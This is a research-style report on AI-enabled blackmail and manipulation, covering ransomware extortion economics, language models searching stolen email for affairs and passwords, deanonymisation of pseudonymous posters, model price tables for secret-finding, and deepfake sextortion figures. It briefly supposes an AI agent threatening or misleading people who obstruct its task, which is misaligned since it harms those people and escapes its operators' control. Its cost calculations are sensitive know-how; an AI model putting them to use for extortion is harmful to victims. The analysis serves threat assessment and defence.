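# AI-Enabled Blackmail and Strategic Manipulation: Threat Models, Evidence and Defences

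## What do blackmail and manipulation need in order to work?

Blackmail and manipulation are ways of getting people to do what they would otherwise refuse to do. Much of the work is reading, writing and talking, which artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do cheaply. Those who might use AI in this way range from fraud gangs to intelligence services. This report calls them aggressive actors, meaning people, groups or states willing to harm others, by threat or deceit, to get their way.

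### Persuasion, manipulation and threats

Researchers commonly use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance through false urgency, fear or guilt. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Coercion means changing what someone does by threatening or imposing a penalty. The paper treats it separately because it narrows the target's choices.

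Suppose a property developer wants a town councillor to vote for a new shopping centre. He could show her an honest traffic study, which is fair persuasion. He could ring her late on the eve of the vote and dwell on local families without work until she feels too guilty to think about traffic, which is manipulation even if every word is true. If he gives her a forged traffic study, he deceives her. If he threatens to cancel her husband's contract, he coerces her. If he obtains her private messages and threatens to publish them unless she votes his way, he blackmails her. Blackmail is coercion by threatening to reveal damaging information, true or fabricated, unless the target meets a demand. Data extortion is similar, but involves stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish it. Leverage is whatever gives a threat its force, such as the councillor's messages or the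 organisation's files.

The line between these categories is less clear than the example suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Some say it bypasses reason, some say it is a form of trickery, and others say it is a form of pressure. On an influential version of the first view, manipulation is hidden influence, but most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are obvious. The encyclopedia also lists "emotional blackmail", where someone threatens to sulk or withdraw a friendship, as a manipulative tactic, although it plainly works by making refusal unpleasant.

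For measurement, the distinction between efficacy and propensity matters more. Efficacy is how far an attempt to influence people changes their beliefs or behaviour. Propensity is how often an AI system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they succeed. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a count of manipulative sentences in a transcript is a poor guide to the damage.

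The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, systems trained to understand and produce text, such as those behind chatbots. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running software or sending messages, over many steps. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that people already misuse AI to produce material for scams and blackmail. It found that such harms are well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

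### The steps of a blackmail attempt

A blackmailer has to choose a target, obtain leverage, make the threat believable, bargain, collect, and avoid capture. The fullest record of these steps comes from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. In November 2019 a gang called Maze began also copying the files and threatening to publish them, and other gangs did the same. Most of these criminals want money and attack many victims, so their records show the steps repeatedly.

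*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examines 452 attacks that organisations reported to the Dutch police or to a firm that helps victims recover. About 28% of the victims paid. In the attacks where the researchers were fairly confident whether data had been stolen, 37.5% of victims paid when it had and 28.9% when it had not. Bargaining cut the average demand from about €1.03 million to €579,000. Gangs that had stolen data lowered their demands by 40%, from €2.96 million to €1.77 million, while those without stolen data lowered theirs by about 70%, from €467,000 to €135,000. Gangs also base their demands on the victim's revenue, so differences between the victims may explain some of the difference in the sums.

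A blackmailer has to make the threat believable, but proof of the theft also helps the victim judge how much harm the threat could do. A victim often cannot tell in the first days whether any data has left the network, and some gangs claim thefts that never happened. In one case that Meurs and colleagues describe, the gang sent a list of the files it had taken. The victim had backups and could have restored its systems without help, but it saw that the files held customers' data and paid to keep them private. Another gang sent a similar list to a different victim, who decided that the files did not matter and refused to pay. The gang then published them.

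Bargaining needs an open channel of communication. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a kidnapper who cannot communicate with the victim's friends or relatives cannot expect a ransom. Blackmailers must also collect payment and avoid capture, and LockBit, for some years the most prolific ransomware group, ran into trouble with both. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its servers, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to Britain's National Crime Agency (2024), in *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*.

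### When an attack pays

A simple condition puts these steps together. An attack on one target is profitable, on average, if

pR − c − qL > 0

Here p is the chance that the target pays, R is the payment, and c is the money and labour the attacker spends on that target. The chance that the authorities catch the attacker is q, and L is what the attacker then loses, for instance through prison or the seizure of funds.

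In an invented example, an attacker demands $5,000 and one target in fifty pays, so pR is $100. The chance of capture is one in a thousand per target, and capture would cost the attacker the equivalent of $50,000, so qL is $50. If labour costs $60 per target, the attacker loses $10 on each attempt. If labour falls to $5, the same attack earns $45 per target, even though it is no more frightening or persuasive. Attacks on ordinary people with modest savings are near this break-even point, but attacks on large organisations are well above it. According to the US Justice Department's *US and UK disrupt LockBit ransomware variant*, LockBit took more than $120 million from over 2,000 victims, which averages roughly $60,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing. With returns of that size, saving a few hundred dollars in labour makes little difference.

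The value of p depends on the people at the other end. A victim who refuses faces exposure with some probability r, and if H is the harm that exposure would do, refusal costs r × H on average. A victim who pays hands over the demand D and still faces exposure with some probability s, at a total cost of D + s × H. Paying is the cheaper course if

H × (r − s) > D

Suppose exposure would do $100,000 of harm, and the victim puts the chance of it at 60% after a refusal and 20% after payment. A calculating victim would pay at most $40,000. If the victim comes to think that the blackmailer will publish half the time even after payment, that maximum drops to $10,000, though the secret is just as damaging. If the victim thinks exposure is equally likely either way, there is no reason to pay. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the same point about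 military threats: their force is proportional to the chance that a state carries them out after a provocation minus the chance that it does so without one.

Real victims do not follow the formula exactly. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the theory of threats, points out that giving in can cost more than the demand because it invites other extortionists. D should then include the cost of the next attack. The effect of the demand's size is also less simple than the formula implies. Houba, Meurs and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, examined 481 incidents from police reports and 237 negotiation transcripts, and found that victims paid more often after a high opening demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. Much of that pattern came from differences in the victims and in how the negotiations went. Firms with higher revenue were more likely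 to negotiate, and firms that could restore everything from backups paid far less often, although backups remove only the harm from losing the files, not the harm from their publication.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

The term r raises a problem because, once a victim has refused, exposure no longer brings in any money and may bring risk. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. Bob can foresee this, so he has little reason to pay. If he can also retaliate in a way that would cost her $2,000, pressing the button costs her $2,500 in total, which makes her threat even weaker.

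Schelling argued that such threats are distinctive because the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind himself to do so. He gives the example of a house buyer who would pay $20,000 but bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, $16,000 becomes the buyer's limit. A threatener can likewise bind himself by staking his reputation on the threat, or by handing it to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. He can also split one large threat into a series of small ones and carry out the first few to show that he will carry out the rest. An AI agent with fixed instructions could in principle act for the threatener, but the victim would have to believe that its owner could not change those instructions.

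Seeming irrational also helps. Schelling wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless someone gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, includes appearing irrational among the tactics that help, along with binding oneself, putting up a forfeit, and leaving the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do.

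Without any such device, a blackmailer's threat depends on whether the blackmailer gains from exposure itself. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who can commit neither to acting after a refusal nor to holding back after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts nothing, because r is zero and the victim knows it. This result does not apply to ransomware gangs, because they will attack again and publishing one victim's files frightens others. Even so, police officers told Meurs and colleagues that some gangs publish only the data of large organisations, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims. An unknown blackmailer who writes only once has no such reputation to protect.

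### Why trust someone who can keep a copy?

A blackmailer makes a threat and also promises silence if the victim complies. Political scientists such as Slantchev (2014) define a threat as a pledge to harm the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit it if it complies. When the material is a digital file, the promise of silence seems nearly worthless, because the blackmailer can copy the file for free and hide the copy anywhere. Schelling described a similar problem with a promise made by the victim. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who would gladly swear not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

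In Shavell and Spier's model, blackmail can fail when the threatener would benefit from exposing the victim. Suppose both sides know the dealings will end on a certain date. On the last day the threatener will publish whatever the victim does, so the victim will not pay. The threatener then has nothing to gain by waiting for that day, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In the terms used above, r and s are both 1, their difference is zero, and the threatener exposes the victim without being paid. When the dealings have no fixed end, the victim may instead pay instalments indefinitely, with the threatener staying quiet in expectation of the next one.

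Extortionists do not always delete stolen data after a victim pays. The National Crime Agency announced that when police took over LockBit's systems, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. In December 2024, a hacker took the records of more than 60 million students from PowerSchool, a US company that supplies software to schools. PowerSchool paid and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. Months later, someone tried to extort individual school boards with the same data (Smalley, 2025, *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*). The company told Education Week (2025) that this may or may not have been the original group. If it was a different group, a victim has to worry about everyone the first extortionist might have sold or lost the files to.

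Despite these cases, Houba and colleagues found no sign in broader evidence that repeat extortion is common. The transcript of a first negotiation might not show a second demand made months later, but the finding suggests that many gangs keep their word, or at least do not come back. Gangs have a commercial reason not to return. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, a study of law and incentives, argues that a victim who expects the blackmailer to return will not pay the first time, so a reputation for coming back discourages blackmail altogether. Li and Liao (2021) found in a theoretical model that this restraint weakens when gangs can sell stolen data, since a sale brings in money whether or not victims trust them.

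The ransomware gang LockBit lost both its servers and its reputation in a police operation. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports figures from Max Smeets, a ransomware researcher who had access to the seized records. He said that 80 of the group's affiliates, the hackers who carried out attacks with its tools, had received payments before the operation. A revived LockBit collected only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. The first figure counts affiliates and the second counts payments, and the arrests must have hurt the group as well, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to lost trust. Smeets also compared press reports on 100 companies that had paid with reports on 100 that had refused, and found that the payers were more likely to make the news. This undercuts the gangs' claim that paying keeps a breach quiet, but it does not show that paying causes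 publicity, because companies with worse breaches may be both more willing to pay and more newsworthy.

### The steps of manipulation

A manipulator must reach the target, hold their attention, change a belief and get them to act on it, but unlike a blackmailer has no promise to keep. Some targets drop out at each step. If a message reaches half of its intended targets, a fifth of those stay with the conversation, a tenth of those change their minds and a tenth of those act on it, then one target in a thousand acts. The attacker's condition still applies, where p is the fraction of targets who act and R is the value of the act, whether a bank transfer, a vote or a leaked password.

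Studies of AI persuasion mostly measure changes in belief, but the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also measured willingness to act. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read cards with one-sided information. Both groups rated the topic again and could then commit in principle to an action and put money behind their view. The researchers had recruited and paid everyone in advance, so the experiments did not test reaching strangers or keeping them in a conversation, which a real manipulator would have to do unaided.

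### Who would do it, and for what

Criminals want money, usually from many victims, and those who plan to continue have some reason to keep their bargains. Both q and L apply fully to them, unless they live where the police leave them alone.

States may want an official's vote, a secret, or the silence of a critic abroad. These have no market price, so a state can spend months on one person when a gang would switch to another target. Foreign courts can seldom punish the state's officers, though getting caught can harm its diplomatic relations. Victims may believe a powerful state's threats more readily than its promises. Myerson argues that strength makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. A victim who expects an intelligence service to return with more demands has less reason to give in to the first.

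Political and commercial rivals differ from both because they often gain from exposure, as a candidate's opponent would from a published scandal. That makes their threat easy to believe and their promise of silence very hard to believe. In Shavell and Spier's model, the victim in this case either pays forever or not at all. Many rivals would do better simply to publish, which would be a smear or a leak rather than blackmail.

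An AI agent might also threaten or mislead someone who stands in the way of its task, without being told to. Its goal would be whatever its instructions and training had led it to pursue, which might not involve money. Prison does not deter software, so the loss L falls on the company or person who runs the agent, if on anyone.

### Where AI might lower the cost

The most obvious saving is in c. Smeets told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates had so many victims that they did not search the stolen files for compromising material that could have raised the ransom, because moving on to the next victim was worth more than the time it would take. A language model that can read the files for very little money could make that search worthwhile, and so change which people are worth attacking. A model could also write the approach and bargain in the victim's own language. It could carry out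 most of manipulation up to the change of belief, since one operator with a model can keep up thousands of conversations. Fabricated images or recordings might supply leverage where no secret exists.

Cheaper attacks could make targets less willing to pay, which would partly offset the attacker's gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a policy of never giving in becomes more attractive when there are many extortionists, because paying one doesn't stop the others. In the attacker's condition, p falls as c does, and we can't tell from theory alone which falls faster.

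Other steps depend on things outside the text. The attacker has to receive money through channels that investigators can watch, and they may find the attacker or the bank account or wallet used. AI might help attackers disguise themselves, but it also gives investigators tools. A model can write a very convincing assurance that the files are gone, but the victim is no more able to check it than before. In manipulation, a person may still agree to do something and then not do it, particularly if it requires a second person's signature or an overnight wait.

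## Can AI find damaging secrets in private data?

Stolen files give a blackmailer no leverage until someone finds the damaging items in them. LockBit's affiliates did not think the search worth their time. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would remove this obstacle, and tested the idea on real emails, recordings and photographs.

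### Many victims or tailored attacks

Criminal hackers have generally had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying one victim closely. Carlini and colleagues explain the choice with a simple formula for the value of a whole campaign:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a way in

Finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it is expensive, so the attacker needs many victims to recover the cost. An attacker with thousands of victims has no time to study each one, and so uses a method that works moderately well on everybody. The usual choice is to encrypt every file, because nearly everyone wants their files back. But losing files is probably not what any particular victim would pay most to prevent. Someone with good backups may pay nothing for the files but a great deal to stop a spouse from seeing one email thread.

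If a language model reads each victim's files, attackers can make more profit from each victim without targeting fewer people. Carlini and colleagues limited this claim to criminal groups of moderate means. They thought the models of early 2025 would add little for states, which already have the resources they need, or for elite hackers stealing millions from a single target. They also argued that the models' unreliability matters less in crime than elsewhere. If one attempt in ten fails because the model made something up, the attacker loses only a tenth of the income.

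### The Enron test

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt after widespread accounting fraud was discovered, and investigators made its employees' emails public. Carlini and colleagues used half a million of these emails, from the mailboxes of 150 employees, as a stand-in for stolen mail.

The researchers first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its finds were real. Running the tool over the whole collection cost $1.50, compared with $60 to $100 for the cheapest models. When the researchers translated a sample of messages, the tool's count in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin fell to 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English count, while the model's count varied by no more than 6% across ten languages.

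An affair, unlike a password, may be recognisable only when someone reads many messages together. The researchers sorted the mail into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, gave each set to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to describe everyone the employee was emailing. In one options trader's mail, the model picked out a woman who appeared to be his wife, since the two discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he flirted and met in secret. It correctly labelled the second relationship an extramarital affair. No other model they tried could find the affair reliably. They estimated the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole collection at several thousand dollars.

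Sound recordings were much cheaper to search. For at most $15, a Google model transcribed and rated 680 Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio. It found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, plus a handful of remarks about illegal acts and some secret codes or card numbers. In one of the three, a speaker asks staff to invent a reason for an unscheduled shutdown. The search cost at most $5 per incriminating discussion, but Enron's recordings were unusually likely to contain them, and the same search of an honest company's calls might find nothing.

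Images produced many more false alarms. The researchers ran a model over a million pictures from a public collection of web images. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, and most of the others were stock photographs or generic pictures such as mock credit cards. At about one cent per picture, the search would cost $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive image. Private photographs revealed more sensitive information. From 540 pictures on one researcher's phone, the models recovered relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, and medical information from a scanned invoice.

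*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) tested malicious software that relies on language models. The models identified 63% to 69% of the ten sensitive files that researchers had planted on each test machine, and did best on personal computers. Planted files may be easier to recognise than real secrets, whose significance can depend on who is reading.

### What a secret costs

If we assume "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, the search cost $20 for each of the 150 mailboxes. It found one usable secret, so the cost per secret would be $3,000.

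The attacker's condition in the previous section, pR − c − qL > 0, needs one change before these numbers fit. The attacker pays to search every mailbox but threatens only the people whose mailboxes contain something. If m is the cost of searching one mailbox and f is the fraction of mailboxes with a usable secret, the attack is profitable when

f × (pR − c − qL) > m

Here p, c and q refer only to the people the attacker threatens. In the Enron test, f was 1/150. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the demand is $5,000, writing and bargaining cost $5 per person, and the risk of capture costs $50. If half of those threatened pay, the bracket comes to $2,445 per person threatened, or about $16 per mailbox searched. The search costs $20 per mailbox, so the attacker loses money. Carlini and colleagues likewise thought their attacks in general were still too expensive in 2025, but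 they expected falling prices to change that.

AI companies bill by the token, a word or piece of a word. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for text that Claude 3.5 Sonnet read, so $3,000 covers about a billion tokens, ignoring the model's much shorter answers. The table below shows what the same billion tokens would cost at late-2026 rates, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the Chinese company DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The last column shows what fraction of the people threatened would have to pay $5,000 for the attacker to break even.

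| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per mailbox | Cost per usable secret | Fraction who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original test) | $3.00 | $20.00 | $3,000 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $26.67 | $4,000 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $13.33 | $2,000 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $3.33 | $500 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $1.47 | $220 | 5.5% |
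| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.67 | $100 | 3.1% |

The best models have not become much cheaper to run, and Opus 5.5 costs more per token than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The saving comes from using small models, which are probably good enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that this small model, released in October 2025, matched the coding performance of Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives it 143 on an index of general capability, against 142 and 143 for two models that Anthropic released in May 2025. Haiku 5.5 is newer. But neither coding scores nor a general index measures how well a model can find a damaging secret, such as an affair, in someone's mail.

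Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, and a search of stolen mail usually can. But Anthropic also notes that Opus 4.7 and later models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which could raise the Claude figures by about a third. The lowest price in the table applies only to prompts up to about the length of a novel. Finding a secret that emerges only from years of messages may require longer, more expensive prompts.

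Even so, the cost of reading has fallen far enough that whether the attack makes money now depends mainly on how many people pay. In the ransomware sample of Meurs and colleagues, about 28% of organisations paid. Many of them had lost access to their files, though, and individuals facing embarrassment may behave differently. If only one person in fifty pays, the attack loses money at every price in the table.

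False alarms also cost a blackmailer more than Carlini and colleagues allow for in their general argument. Someone falsely accused of an affair will probably not pay and can go to the police with little to fear. The image test produced 16.5 false alarms for every true find. At that rate, if each threat cost an attacker $55 in labour and risk, the false alarms would add about $900 to the cost of each real secret. Having a person check the finds first would be cheaper, but it would bring back some of the labour the model was supposed to save.

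### Would it work on anyone else's mail?

The Enron emails are more than twenty years old, and many models have probably been trained on them. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) uses them for research on searching private material partly because they are free and easy to get, and the collection comes with labels such as "Purely Personal". Claude 3.5 Sonnet might therefore have been trained on the trader's messages, or on discussion of them, before the test. However, the model pointed to evidence in the messages, and other models that had probably been trained on the same public data could not find the affair reliably, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researcher's phone photographs are better evidence on this point because they were private, but they came from only one person and mostly revealed personal details rather than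 anything shameful.

The rate of one secret in 150 mailboxes is also uncertain. The researchers asked the model about relationships, so it may have left out other secrets, such as a falsified expense claim or a concealed illness. Without a full list of the employees' secrets, we also don't know how many affairs it missed. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, suggests that nearly everyone has something worth hiding, such as an affair, a lie on a résumé or cheating in an exam, and adds that recent malware has begun to look for such secrets. If a model could find one usable secret in every mailbox, the cost per secret in the original test would have been $20 instead of $3,000, but the Enron result does not show that it could. People also put different things in email now, and Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact counts.

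Nobody tested whether the trader would have paid. The emails may not show how much exposure would have hurt him, because his wife might already have known. But genuine messages make a threat easy to believe, since the blackmailer can quote them.

The test also starts after the hardest part of the crime, because Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker is already running software on the victim's computer. If getting into each mailbox costs $10, that adds $1,500 to the cost of each secret at the Enron rate. With Haiku 5.5 and longer prompts, the fraction of people who must pay then rises from 11% to 41%. A gang that has already stolen a company's files to demand an ordinary ransom has already spent that money, so it can add the search cheaply. The same would be true of a state with a store of stolen government records.

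### Secrets in public posts

A blackmailer can work from public posts without breaking into anything. People write under pseudonyms about their debts, illnesses, affairs and employers, and the blackmailer gains leverage by linking an account to its owner.

Language models can infer personal details that a writer never states. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to protect themselves, lists location, age, income and sex among the attributes that models infer from text. Removing the names of people and cities does little if the text still mentions a recognisable landmark. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Du and colleagues that their system extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Accuracy figures depend on the scoring. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) scores a model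 both on its first guess and on its top three, so a model that answers Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, for someone in Qatar is wrong on the first measure and right on the second. An estimate of income could help a blackmailer set the demand, much as ransomware gangs use a company's revenue, but the blackmailer would still need the writer's name.

Lermen and colleagues tested how often an AI agent could identify people from their forum posts. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct name cost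 roughly $1.50 to $6.

These people had never tried to hide, and the researchers warn that they are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The researchers also anonymised two smaller sets of Reddit accounts in the same way. The agent identified 25% to 52% of the owners, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right. They then tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to name 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the true success rate is uncertain.

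They then ran larger tests without web search, in which models matched accounts against a fixed pool. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the models found 45.1% of the right accounts when 99% of their matches had to be correct. An older statistical method found 0.1% at the same standard. When the only evidence was what people had written about films in different Reddit communities, the models matched only 2.8% of users at that standard. When 90% of matches had to be correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

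Those tests assume that every account has a match somewhere in the pool, which a real attacker cannot count on. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the fraction of matches that are correct:

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)u)

Here π is the fraction of accounts that have a match in the pool. For an account with a match, t is the chance of naming the right person and w is the chance of naming the wrong one. For an account without a match, u is the chance of naming anyone. Suppose t is 50% and both w and u are 1%. If every account has a match, 98% of the names are right. If only one account in a hundred has a match, two-thirds of the names are wrong. An attacker can reduce these errors by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even with one matchable account in 10,000, their method could find about 9% of the matchable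 people, with 90% of its names correct.

Memory could have helped the models in these tests too, since they were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. But letting a model reason more raised the share of LinkedIn matches it found, with 99% of its answers correct, from 36.0% to 45.1%, which suggests it was at least partly working the answers out.

Search histories were the material closest to what a blackmailer would want. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' searches without their names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 40 of these histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. This success rate can't be generalised to all users, because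 the researchers picked promising histories. But identifying a user also links that person to their searches about illness, legal trouble, debt and family crises.

Ko and colleagues also found that results can vary greatly between models. They repeated a well-known experiment that uses a few slightly altered Netflix film ratings to find one person's record among 1,000. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, while the older method had a success rate of 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on its settings. With eight, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. In a separate set of constructed cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20, although the task was ordinary analysis and nobody had asked for a name.

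Blackmail based on public posts may be more profitable than blackmail based on stolen mail, because the attacker can start with accounts that already contain a damaging admission and then needs only the name. Suppose an agent can identify only one in twenty careful posters. At $4 per attempt, each name costs $80. With the same $55 added for labour and risk, the attacker breaks even on a $5,000 demand if 2.7% of the people threatened pay, which is lower than any figure in the table. Wrong names would raise that threshold, and none of these studies tested whether anyone would pay. People can also deny owning a pseudonymous account much more easily than a stolen mailbox.

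## Do fabricated images and recordings give a blackmailer leverage?

A blackmailer who fabricates evidence can threaten a target who has done nothing worth hiding, unlike one who has to find a real secret in stolen mail or old forum posts. The target only has to fear that other people will believe the fake, or that it will hurt even if nobody believes it.

### What a fake changes

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, points out in *Deepfake nudes and young people* that a deepfake can target anyone, regardless of what they have shared before.

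Fabrication lowers the attacker's costs by raising f, the fraction of people with a usable secret, from 1/150 in the Enron mailboxes to nearly 1. Using the earlier invented figures of a $5,000 demand and $55 per threat in labour and risk, a blackmailer who looks for real secrets at the lowest search price breaks even if 3.1% of the people threatened pay. One who uses fakes needs only 1.1%, about a third as many, ignoring the small cost of making the fakes.

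For the victim, paying is the cheaper course if H × (r − s) > D, where r and s are the chances of exposure after refusing and after paying, and D is the demand. A fake changes H, the harm that exposure would do, which has two parts:

H = bB + E

Here b is the chance that the people the victim cares about believe the fake, and B is the harm if they do. E is the harm that follows even if nobody believes it, such as the humiliation of knowing that colleagues have looked at it. E may be most of the harm from a sexual image, but it is close to zero for a forged bank statement.

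### How often extortionists use fakes

The best records concern sexual extortion, or sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, real or fake. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). In the same year, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects American companies' reports of child sexual exploitation, received more than 50,000 reports of sextortionists demanding money from minors, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). At least three dozen teenage boys in the United States are known to have taken their own lives because of this crime, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

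Neither total shows how many extortionists used AI, but some other figures come closer. *Analysis of Report Remove*, from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), includes a count of faked imagery. The IWF helps run Report Remove, which lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,953 young people. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis of NCMEC's reports. The table shows what each source counted.

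| Source | Cases counted | Share involving AI or fakes |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 89,129 extortion complaints of every kind, 2025 | 2% mention AI |
| NCMEC | More than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors, 2025 | Not separated |
| IWF | 1,894 requests to Report Remove, with or without extortion, 2025 | 21% include imagery the child believed was faked |
| Thorn | 285 young Americans who had experienced sextortion as minors | 13% report an AI deepfake |
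| Wolbers and colleagues | About 220 Australian adolescents who had experienced it | About 40% report digitally manipulated material |
| Thorn and NCMEC, cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues | Financial sextortion reports with identifiable tactics | 11% involve fabricated sexual images |

The FBI's 2% figure is probably too low. It covers only complaints that refer to AI, and a victim may call an image "edited" without saying how, or not notice that a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved. Some people may also inflate the figure by wrongly suspecting AI, or by describing a real image as fake because that is easier. The category also includes threats of violence and prosecution, so even a perfect count of AI complaints would not show how many involved sextortion.

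NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation, but this much larger number is not a count of sextortion cases. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the reports after detecting suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing that investigators could act on. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the rest into categories such as possessing AI-made abuse images or altering existing ones. None of the categories is sextortion, although more than 133,000 reports contained too little information to show what part AI had played.

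The IWF's British figures also do not show how many sexual extortion cases involved fakes. Of the 1,175 Report Remove cases in which analysts confirmed illegal imagery, 394 showed signs of sexual extortion, nearly all of boys aged 14 to 17. The IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) describes these as blackmail attempts made after a child sent images, which suggests that most of the leverage came from real images. But analysts do see extortionists fabricate images of children who have shared none.

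Reports of suspected fakes are rising. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 such reports to Report Remove in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Children have been able to mark an image as faked only since 2025, and the service has become better known, so some of the increase may come from better reporting. The "faked" label also covers ordinary image editing.

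Thorn asked survey respondents directly about AI, but its 13% represents only about 37 people, and sampling error alone could move that share by about four percentage points either way. The survey ran in autumn 2024, so the share may have grown since. A larger group, 23%, said someone had passed off a picture of another person as them, which requires no AI. The Australian figure is higher still, perhaps because "digitally manipulated" covers much more than AI. Fabricated images appear in a substantial minority of cases involving young people, but nobody has good figures on how often extortionists use them against adults.

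### Why pay over an image you know is false?

Suppose an adult receives a fabricated sexual image of himself. He thinks exposure would do $5,000 of harm even if nobody believed the image, and another $10,000 if people did. He also thinks paying would cut the chance of exposure by 40 percentage points. If he is 90% sure that people would believe the image, he would pay up to $5,600. At 10%, he would pay up to $2,400, and if he were certain that nobody would believe it, he would still pay up to $2,000.

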